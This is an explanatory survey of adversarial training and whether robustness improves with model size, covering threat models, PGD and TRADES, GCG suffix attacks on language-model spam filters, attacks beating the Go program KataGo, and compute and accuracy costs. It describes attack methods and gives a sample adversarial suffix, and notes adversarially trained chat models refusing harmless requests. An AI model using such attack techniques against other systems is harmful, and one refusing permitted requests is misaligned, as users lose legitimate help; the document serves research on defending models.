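# Adversarial training and whether it makes robustness scale with model size

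## Adversarial robustness and the question of scale

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. The problem came to attention in 2013 with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, and has since turned up in speech recognisers, game-playing programs and language models. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, train it on the attacked inputs paired with their correct answers, and generate new attacks as it learns. Over the same years, developers improved most other abilities of these systems by making the models larger and training them on more data. Researchers still disagree about whether increasing size also improves robustness, either on its own or combined with adversarial training.

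### Two attacks

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A computer stores each photograph as 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. Under the limit researchers write as 8/255, an attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A person usually sees no difference. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tests a standard network that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0% under attack within this limit.

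Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for inputs changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. They had expected tiny changes not to affect a good classifier, since such changes cannot turn one object into another. They also found that images altered to fool one network often fool a second, even when the second was trained on different images, so the weakness is not specific to one network.

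Text offers a similar case. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned existing language models into spam filters by training them further on labelled email. One ordinary message in their data is an automatic notice that a scheduled download has failed and that somebody must step in by hand. The attack adds ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end, starting with "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". A search procedure picks tokens that push the filter towards the wrong answer, but any office worker would still recognise the message as ordinary mail, if slightly odd. The attack can also help spam get past the filter. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* that they chose this attack because a few extra tokens are unlikely to alter what a message means.

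### How researchers score robustness

Both cases limit what the attacker may do. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a horse with one of a ship and claim to have fooled the classifier. A threat model states what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), treat it as part of the defence and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Their reason is that a claim of robustness has to be falsifiable. "This classifier is robust" is too vague to test, but a single counterexample would disprove "no change of up to 8/255 per pixel makes this classifier err". In the image case above, the goal is any wrong class and the capability is the 8/255 limit. In the email case, the attacker may only add ten tokens at the end. Attacks differ in the knowledge they require. Some need the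 model's internal workings, while others need only the chance to submit inputs and see the outputs.

Three scores recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under attack. For an image $x$ with correct class $c^*$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_{c} \; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \tfrac{8}{255},$$

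where $p(c \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and the second condition says that no single number in the image moves by more than 8/255. The model passes on that image if no such $\delta$ exists. Nobody can check every possible $\delta$, so in practice researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that survive. For image classifiers the standard set is AutoAttack, a combination of four. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the resulting figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may come along and break more images.

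Work on language models more often uses the attack success rate, the share of inputs handled correctly before the attack that the model handles wrongly after it. Say a filter sorts 950 of 1,000 emails correctly and an attack flips 190 of those. The attack success rate is 190/950, or 20%; clean accuracy is 95%, and robust accuracy is 76%. In general

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

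Howe and colleagues leave out the 50 emails that the filter got wrong without any attack, since an error on one of those could come from a lack of ability. That makes the attack success rate the better score for comparing a small model with a large one, because it does not count a large model's higher ordinary accuracy as robustness.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data, or the compute (amount of arithmetic) used in training. In the simplest form, the model's loss, a measure of its error, falls as a power of its size, $L = A N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the network and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, every doubling of size would cut the loss by about 7%. Scaling laws became central to the field in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues showed that they predict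 the performance of language models well. A lower loss does not guarantee better performance on every task. For instance, larger models of that period answered questions about common misconceptions incorrectly more often than smaller ones did.

### Failures of skill and failures of disposition

Whether we should expect robustness to increase with model size depends on what kind of property it is. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* describes someone who buys apples for an employer, believing that the employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges. Christiano does not count this as a failure of alignment, because the buyer was trying to do what the employer wanted and had the facts wrong. More knowledge would have prevented the mistake. A property is competence-like when its failures are of this sort, so that general improvement should reduce them.

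If the buyer knows about the oranges but brings apples anyway because the fruit seller pays a commission, a course on fruit won't help the employer. Someone has to work directly on what the buyer is disposed to do. In Christiano's terms, knowledge and ability make an assistant better but not more aligned. A property that fails in this way is motivation-like.

If robustness is like a competence, it should rise with model size even if nobody trains for it, roughly as accuracy on hard pictures does, and special training would only speed up the rise. If it is like a motivation, it might rise, fall or stay flat with size, and only training aimed at that one property would change it reliably.

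"Motivation-like" means only that the failures come from responses instilled by training rather than from a lack of skill. A spam filter has no wishes, and Christiano grants that it is unclear how to apply words such as "motive" to an AI system. Failures that look like a lack of skill may not all disappear as models grow. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into a consistent part, where a model goes wrong the same way each time, and a scattered part, where its failures vary between attempts. In several of the paper's settings, the scattered part made up a larger share of the errors of larger, more capable models, though a larger model can have a larger scattered share and still make fewer errors overall. Hägele, Gema and colleagues judged it unlikely that scale alone would remove the scatter.

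### The expectation, and FAR.AI's case against it

Many people in AI safety believed, often without argument, that models would become more robust as they became more capable. Their reasoning was probably that adversarial examples exist because networks process images crudely. Better networks would process them more as people do, and people are not fooled by invisible changes to pixels. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe a blunt version of this argument, in which a system that could be fooled by such trivial changes would not count as superintelligent, so scaling must solve the problem. They list it among arguments they call dubious, alongside equally quick arguments for the opposite conclusion.

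In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, disputed the expectation that scale would make models robust. It knew of no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and image classifiers were still vulnerable after nearly a decade of intense work. It compared the best classifiers of the day on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The best ordinary model classified 91.0% of clean images correctly. DensePure, a leading robust method, could guarantee correct answers on 77.8% of images when the permitted changes were extremely small, but on only 54.6% when they were three times as large, though these were still far too small for a person to see. AlexNet, a network from 2012, had classified 62% of clean images correctly.

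FAR.AI also pointed to a loss of accuracy in robust models. DensePure classified 84% of clean images correctly, a level that ordinary models had reached four years earlier, and theoretical work suggested that some trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent. If so, the most capable system at any given time may be among the easier ones to exploit, since its developers have not given up capability for robustness.

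Attacks on Go programs suggest that reaching or exceeding human ability does not by itself remove the kind of adversarial weakness seen in image classifiers. KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any human professional. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained an opponent against it with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and this opponent beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. One of the researchers then learned the strategy and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. FAR.AI's researchers had picked Go because they expected it to be a hard target. A Go program is built to resist an opponent, and KataGo also searches ahead through possible moves, which should catch blunders. Search did defeat an earlier, cruder attack, but a later version of the attack still won 76% of games when KataGo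 examined ten million positions per move.

It is less clear how much this proves about scale. Go programs are narrow, and FAR.AI allowed that more general systems might do better. Its evidence on that point was thinner. Language models, the most general systems available, remained exploitable after considerable adversarial training, but they were also much less capable than they are now. FAR.AI also conceded that incompetence is one of the main reasons current systems are vulnerable, and KataGo is known to struggle with positions that call for careful counting. On that reading, the Go result shows a gap in the program's skill that its average performance had hidden. FAR.AI offered subjective guesses of a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, 45% after it, and 35% never. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

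Training the Go program KataGo on positions from attacks has not made it robust. After its developer added these positions to its training, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attack of the same kind that won 56% of games against the retrained program at 65,536 positions per move. The original attack won 97%, so the training helped, and it may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

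### The puzzle

Robustness looks like a skill, since a network that calls a horse a ship because of invisible noise has made a mistake, but the evidence on how it changes with model size does not follow the pattern seen for other skills. In a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI summed up the results for language models without adversarial training as "it's a mess". On the spam task, the attack success rate fell from around 90% to 10%, but only over a thousandfold increase in size, and on some other tasks size did little. Adversarial training, by contrast, works. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% robust accuracy with it on CIFAR-10, at the same 8/255 limit at which the standard network scored 0%.

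Part of the confusion is that different tests of "robustness" measure different things. Ren and colleagues ranked models by general capability and checked how well that ranking predicted their scores on safety tests. The correlation with ordinary accuracy was 97.9% for ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, but −41.8% for images altered by an attack within 8/255. Results for language models split in the same way: scores on older tests with tricky or reworded text rose with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) fell slightly. The image models in this comparison had all gone through adversarial training, so the negative correlation may partly reflect the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and it cannot show how size affects an undefended network. It is still hard to reconcile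 with the idea that robustness to attack is just another part of general capability.

Recent results with much stronger models are mixed. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests AI agents that shop for a user in an environment whose incentives conflict with the user's. Among three sizes of GPT-5.6, all at low reasoning effort, the share of best purchases rose with size from 0% to 11.7% to 51.7%, and the largest model reached 90% at high effort. Three sizes of the older GPT-5 all scored 0%. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compares ten models on tasks with controlled disturbances and finds only a weak tendency for more capable models to be more robust. Two DeepSeek models one point apart in general capability differed more than tenfold in how much their performance dropped under one benchmark's disturbances. Neither study isolates the effect of size, because the companies also train these models in undisclosed ways, and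 neither uses 8/255 attacks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published trends for a range of safety properties, including reports that jailbreak and adversarial robustness improve, worsen or stay the same with scale.

Experiments that vary both model size and adversarial training are more informative, and three of their findings matter most for deciding what kind of property robustness is. The first is whether larger models gain more from the training. FAR.AI had proposed comparing how quickly robustness and capability improve with scale. The gap between them widens if robustness improves more slowly and eventually closes if it improves faster. If robustness is a skill, a larger model should need fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of it. But larger models learn most things from fewer examples, probably including dispositions, so this finding alone cannot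 show whether robustness is a skill or a disposition.

Where the gains stop is a separate question. If robust accuracy keeps rising towards that of a careful human observer as models, data and compute grow, then scale improves robustness as it does other skills. If it levels off well short of that, either the method lacks something that scale cannot supply or the test contains examples that no one could get right.

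The robustness gained from adversarial training may not extend to new attacks. A spam filter trained against adversarial suffixes might learn what makes an email spam regardless of the noise around it, which should protect it against attacks it has never met. Or it might learn to ignore the last ten tokens whenever they look strange. Both filters would do equally well against the attack they trained on, but only the second would fail if the attacker moved the same gibberish to the top of the message.

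## How adversarial training works and what it costs

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers inside it that can change, until its average loss on the training examples is low. Adversarial training does the same for the worst version of each example that an attacker could make within the threat model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as one formula, which most later work still uses:

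$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct class, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the loss. The attacker's change $\delta$ comes from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the largest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over the data $\mathcal{D}$, and the trainer chooses the parameters that make this average as low as possible, which is the outer minimum.

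If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no allowed change to the image fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses. But training, like testing, can only search for the worst change and may miss it, so the robustness it produces depends on how good the search is.

### One training step on an image

The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under the 8/255 limit, the attacker may change a pixel value of 120 in a CIFAR-10 image to anything from 112 to 128.

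1. The search starts from a random point in the allowed range, say 125. It does this for all 3,072 numbers at once.
2. A forward pass runs the altered image through the network and gives the loss. A backward pass then works back through the network to find the gradient, which shows for each number whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Every number moves a fixed distance in the harmful direction. With a step of 2, the 125 becomes 127.
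4. If a number has left its range, the search puts it back at the edge. Another step up would take 127 to 129, so the value becomes 128. This is the projection.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the trainer computes the loss on the finished image with its original label and updates the parameters to lower it, exactly as if this were an ordinary training image.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

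$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the return to the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten, which is enough to cross the whole range of 16 from one end to the other. The next time the same picture comes up, the parameters have changed and the search starts afresh.

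Mądry and colleagues tested whether a few small steps can find something close to the worst change by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were all close together. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. When they trained networks against a weaker attack that takes one large step, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to PGD.

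Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In exchange, the adversarially trained version classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. AutoAttack later reduced this to 44%, so the conjecture held up fairly well in this case.

### TRADES and the weight β

The formula above trains only on attacked images, which leaves no direct way to say how much ordinary accuracy is worth. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may get the image wrong even without an attack, or it may get the clean image right but sit so close to the boundary between two classes that a small change pushes it over. The robust error is the sum of the two. Their method, TRADES,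 gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the second term is large when an allowed change can shift the network's answer and small when it can't, even if the answer is wrong. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes instability relative to ordinary mistakes. At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the best solution approaches a network that gives the same answer to every image, which makes it perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

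Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a range of weights. These are their results against a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the value from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robustness by 18. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points but raises robustness by only 6. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy barely changed over the same range. So the tradeoff depends on the data, and probably on the network too.

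The second term doesn't contain the label $y$, so a trainer can compute it on unlabelled images. The gradient of the KL term is zero at the clean image because the two answers are identical there. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny random nudge to the image before starting the search. Bartoldson and colleagues use TRADES with $\beta = 5$.

### The loop for language models

Howe and colleagues start with a text classifier, such as their spam filter trained on 20,000 labelled examples, and then train it adversarially in rounds.

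1. They attack 200 training examples, searching for suffixes that fool the model as it currently stands.
2. They add the 200 attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a pool that grows from round to round.
3. They put together a training set of 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some clean.
4. They train the model on this set, save a copy for later testing, and go back to step 1.

In the first round the training set holds 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. The number of attacked examples rises to 800 by the fourth round and stays there. Once the pool holds more than 800 examples, the procedure favours recent ones and those on which the model's loss is high.

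The attack also gets stronger as training goes on, from about 8 search iterations per example in the first rounds to 64 in the last. An attack of fixed strength would rarely succeed against the later models, leaving them little to learn from. Larger models train for fewer rounds because each round takes more compute. To keep total compute similar, the smallest models get 60 rounds, a model with a billion parameters gets 8 and the 12-billion-parameter model gets 5.

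Adversarial training on images attacks every picture each time it comes up, always against the current network. The language-model loop makes only 200 new attacks per round because attacks take a lot of computation. After the first few rounds, most of the attacked examples it trains on were aimed at earlier versions of the model. The training still greatly lowers the attack success rate at every model size.

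### Why searching over words costs more

Pixel values can be changed by small amounts, so an attacker can use the gradient to adjust all 3,072 values in a 32×32 color image in one step, which takes one forward and one backward pass. In text, no token is halfway between "honesty" and "debtors", so the attacker has to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token suffixes.

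Howe and colleagues use a search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which begins with ten arbitrary tokens. In each iteration, it uses the gradient to list 256 promising replacements for each position. The gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly, because it describes tiny changes and a swap is a large one. GCG therefore runs the model on 128 of the candidate swaps and keeps the best.

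A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so one GCG iteration takes the equivalent of about 131 forward passes, 3 for the gradient and 128 for the candidates. At 64 iterations, attacking one example takes about 8,400 forward passes, compared with about 20 for an image. In the last round, 200 attacks would take about 1.7 million forward passes, while training once on the 1,000 mixed examples takes the equivalent of 3,000. Real code needs less compute for the attacks because it can reuse its work on the unchanged text before the suffix. But even if this reduced the search's compute fifty-fold, the search would still use more than 90% of the total.

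PGD can attack a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts tokens, because they are continuous. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compared training on these attacks with an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. The earlier method used about 128.5 times as much computation per attacked example and 299 times as much for a whole training run. Training on embedding attacks also made the models much harder to fool with actual text.

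He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that the search still takes about two-thirds of the compute when training uses eight PGD steps to attack a model's internal states in the same continuous way. They reduced total compute by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness, by searching on a cut-down copy of the model and training only a small add-on.

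Training on attacks that take less compute to generate may also work less well for some purposes. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is given to process. It tests six versions of embedding-space training on one 8-billion-parameter model. Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for plain training on a fixed set of text attacks. The differences are small and come from a single model, but none of the six versions beat the fixed set, and the rest of the paper uses text attacks.

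### Where the number 7,822 comes from

Researchers measure the compute of a training run in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. For ordinary language models the usual estimate is

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. The 6 is easy to account for. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2, and the backward pass costs twice as much, which makes 4. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues use

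$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \times N \times D,$$

where $D$ now counts images. They checked this against more than 9,000 measurements from 233 combinations of model and dataset, and it was never off by more than 1%. Their scaling laws rest on it.

It would be easy to read these two formulas as saying that adversarial training costs 1,300 times as much as ordinary training. It doesn't. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give the figures needed to rebuild the constant. WideResNet-28-10, a standard image network, has 36 million parameters and uses 10.5 billion FLOPs for one forward pass on one image. That is about 290 FLOPs per parameter. A larger network of the same family, with 266 million parameters and 77.6 billion FLOPs, gives the same ratio. Then:

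- A forward and a backward pass together cost three forward passes: 290 × 3 = 870. This is ordinary training.
- Adversarial training costs nine times as much per image: 870 × 9 = 7,830.

The factor of 9 comes from counting compute in units of one forward pass. Each of the ten PGD steps takes 2 units, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, which takes less compute than usual because it computes gradients only for the image and not for the parameters. Getting the answer on the clean image takes 1 more unit, bringing the count to 21. The TRADES update then takes 6, twice the ordinary 3, because it handles two versions of each image. The total is 27, compared with 3 for an ordinary training step.

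The factor of 1,300 is the product of about 145 from the architecture and 9 from the adversarial part. The 145 arises because an image network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, using each parameter many times, while a language model uses each parameter about once per token. The comparison is also between one image and one token. An email of 500 tokens takes 500 × 6 = 3,000 FLOPs per parameter in ordinary training, which is more than the 870 for a small picture.

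Training the 36-million-parameter network on 100 million images would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs with ordinary training and about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ with adversarial training. This factor of 9 would be smaller with fewer attack steps and far larger for a method that searched over words for every training example, so the factor for images can't be used to estimate the compute needed for language models.

### The cost in clean accuracy

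Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but leave out what the same network would have scored without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that score for all 186 models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. These classifiers fall under four threat models. Three limit how much an attacker can change each number in the image, and the fourth limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5.

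The table shows how far robust models fall below ordinary ones in clean accuracy, in percentage points, on average. The middle columns compare each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design, or of a similar design if nobody has published a figure for the same one. The last column compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary model of any design trained without extra data.

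| Dataset and limit | Models | Same or similar design | Same design only | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and adversarial training lowers accuracy about twice as much there. The 17.5 is probably too high, though. The gap reported for the most robust CIFAR-100 model implies that an ordinary network of similar design scores 95.34%, but ordinary networks of this family score around 80% on CIFAR-100. VanillaBench uses exactly 95.34% for the stand-in network on CIFAR-10, so a CIFAR-10 number seems to have got into the wrong comparison. The 14.0 in the next column leaves out all stand-ins and is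 the safer figure, although it rests on only ten models.

The most robust models still have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust model has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. Across the four threat models, the most robust models trail the best ordinary model of their year by between 4 and 21 points. Part of the gap is due to design, because robust models often use older architectures than the top ordinary models. Comparing robust and ordinary models of the same design may understate how much clean accuracy adversarial training itself loses, because about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 trained on extra data, which also raises clean accuracy.

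Adversarial training seems to harm language classifiers less than image classifiers. When Howe and colleagues trained against GCG, accuracy on clean text held steady or improved for models of every size. The added tokens are separate from the message, so a model can perhaps learn to ignore them without losing anything it needs, whereas a change to the pixels is mixed in with the picture. Adversarial training can harm chat models in a different way, by making them refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the earlier model trained on GCG suffixes often refused such requests when they were worded like the harmful ones in its training data.

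## What a larger network adds in image classification

A larger network recovers some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and classifies more attacked images correctly. Accuracy on attacked images keeps improving at sizes where ordinarily trained networks gain almost nothing from being larger, though the experiments behind this finding used attacks of very different strength.

### The first comparisons

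Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 on batches in which half the images were attacked. The attack took one gradient step towards the class the network considered least likely. They then trained a deeper version, with two more blocks of layers, in the same way. With perturbations of 8/255, the original network classified 74.5% of attacked images correctly and the deeper one 75.6%. The deeper network lost 0.6 points of accuracy on clean images, compared with 0.8 for the original.

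In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the deeper network was more accurate under attack than the smaller one, both without adversarial training (30.0% to 27.2%) and with it (75.6% to 74.5%). They concluded that deeper models benefit more from adversarial training, but the training added 45.6 points to the deeper network and 47.3 to the smaller one.

Another experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of size better. The researchers kept the design fixed and multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. At each size they trained one network with adversarial training and one without. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, so that a network would not score higher just for classifying ordinary images better. Without adversarial training, an intermediate size was the most robust. With adversarial training, the ratio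 rose consistently with size and came close to 1 at double width.

That ratio came from the one-step attack, which is weak. Against an attack of several small steps at 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 3.0% of images correctly, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary one. Training on the stronger attack did not help either, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that resisting it might take much larger models.

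Mądry and colleagues came to a similar view a year later, that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. Their clearest case is handwritten digits, for which Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read the numbers off the Mądry group's charts. Small networks stayed at about 10% robust accuracy, the same as guessing among ten digits. Robust accuracy jumped to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million.

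### Depth and width after adversarial training

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, looked for the depth at which adding layers stops helping. They increased the depth of ResNets, a family of image networks, from the usual 152 layers to 638, and trained them only on attacked ImageNet pictures. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, and it took 30 steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class in training and 2,000 in testing.

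| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

With ordinary training, clean accuracy barely improved beyond 200 layers, and going from 152 to 338 layers added only 0.5 points. With adversarial training, the same increase in depth added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, and going to 638 layers added another 2.1. Clean accuracy under adversarial training also rose by about 5 points over the whole range, so the shallower networks were probably too small to fit even their training images.

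Part of this contrast exists because robust accuracy has more room to improve. An ordinary ResNet-152 already classifies 78.9% of clean images correctly, while the adversarially trained one classifies 42.2% correctly under attack. The attack also has to push each image into one named class, which is harder than pushing it into any wrong class, so the robust figures are higher than they would be under an attack without that restriction.

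The training recipe mattered more than depth. At 152 layers, training on attacked images alone instead of a mixture of attacked and clean ones raised robust accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2%, about four times the gain from quadrupling the depth. Kurakin and colleagues had used a mixture, which may partly explain why they saw no benefit from training on stronger attacks.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) varied the depth and width of WideResNets together on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A WideResNet's name gives its number of layers and then its width. WideResNet-28-10 averaged 50.8% robust accuracy over ten training runs, with a spread of about 0.2 points. WideResNet-46-20, which has roughly seven times as many parameters, scored 53.2%.

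Increasing depth was a better use of training time than increasing width. A 46-layer network of width 15 and a 28-layer network of width 20 each took about five hours to train, and the deeper one scored 0.96 points higher. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 extra images to the training data, the deeper network still led by 0.66 points. At 28 layers, increasing the width from 15 to 20 made no measurable difference (51.79% and 51.78%).

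These are modest gains for the extra parameters. The additional images alone raised WideResNet-28-10 from 50.8% to 58.4%, about three times the gain from the sevenfold increase in size. Gowal and colleagues got their best result, 65.9%, by combining the images with a 267-million-parameter network and several training refinements. The 36-million-parameter network reached about 62.8% with similar refinements.

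### When extra width does not help

Wider networks can look no more robust than narrower ones when trained with the same settings. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Researchers had usually tuned the method's weight β on a small network and reused that value on large ones.

As TRADES does, Wu and colleagues separated mistakes on clean images from predictions that change under attack. Perturbation stability is their term for the share of images whose prediction doesn't change, whether it is right or wrong. The table gives their results against a 20-step PGD attack.

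| Width | Clean accuracy, β = 6 | Stability, β = 6 | Robust accuracy, β = 6 | Best β | Robust accuracy, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

At β = 6, stability falls as the networks get wider. From width 1 to width 5, clean accuracy rises enough that robust accuracy still improves, but from width 5 to width 10 both barely change. At β = 18, the widest network has the highest robust accuracy, but it beats the width-5 network by less than a percentage point with about four times as many parameters.

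The wider network also fell behind with the original method of Mądry and colleagues, which corresponds to a fixed weight of 1 in Wu and colleagues' version of the loss. At that weight, width 10 scored 50.1% and width 5 scored 50.9%. At a weight of 2, width 10 scored 55.8% and width 5 scored 54.1%. Comparing sizes at a single weight can therefore understate the benefit of size. This may partly explain the flat result between widths 15 and 20 in Gowal and colleagues' comparison of depth and width, which used the original method.

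Tuning the weight on a large network is slow. Six trials at width 10 took 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues instead tuned a very thin network once, measured the ratio between its ordinary loss and its stability loss, and adjusted the weight while training a wide network to keep the same ratio. This took 50 hours in all and gave 56.5%.

They also offered an explanation for the loss of stability. In a simplified network, they proved that the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it can change as the input changes, is at most proportional to the square root of the width. This upper limit allows wider networks to have steeper slopes but doesn't prove that they do. In real networks, they did measure steeper slopes at greater width.

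### Why robustness might need more parameters

The usual explanation for why robustness needs a larger network comes from Mądry and colleagues. Suppose a straight line separates dots of two colours on a sheet of paper, and a square around each dot marks the changes an attacker may make. The line will probably cut through some of the squares. A boundary that keeps every square whole and on its own side has to bend around their corners, and a boundary with many bends takes more parameters to describe. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the square becomes a cube in 3,072 dimensions.

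Bubeck and Sellke turned a version of this idea into a theorem. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$, which is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that no small change to the input can move the answer far. Take $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, with labels between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with $p$ parameters. Suppose the labels contain some noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, and that $f$ fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, with an average squared error of at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$. Then, with high probability and leaving out logarithmic factors,

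$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

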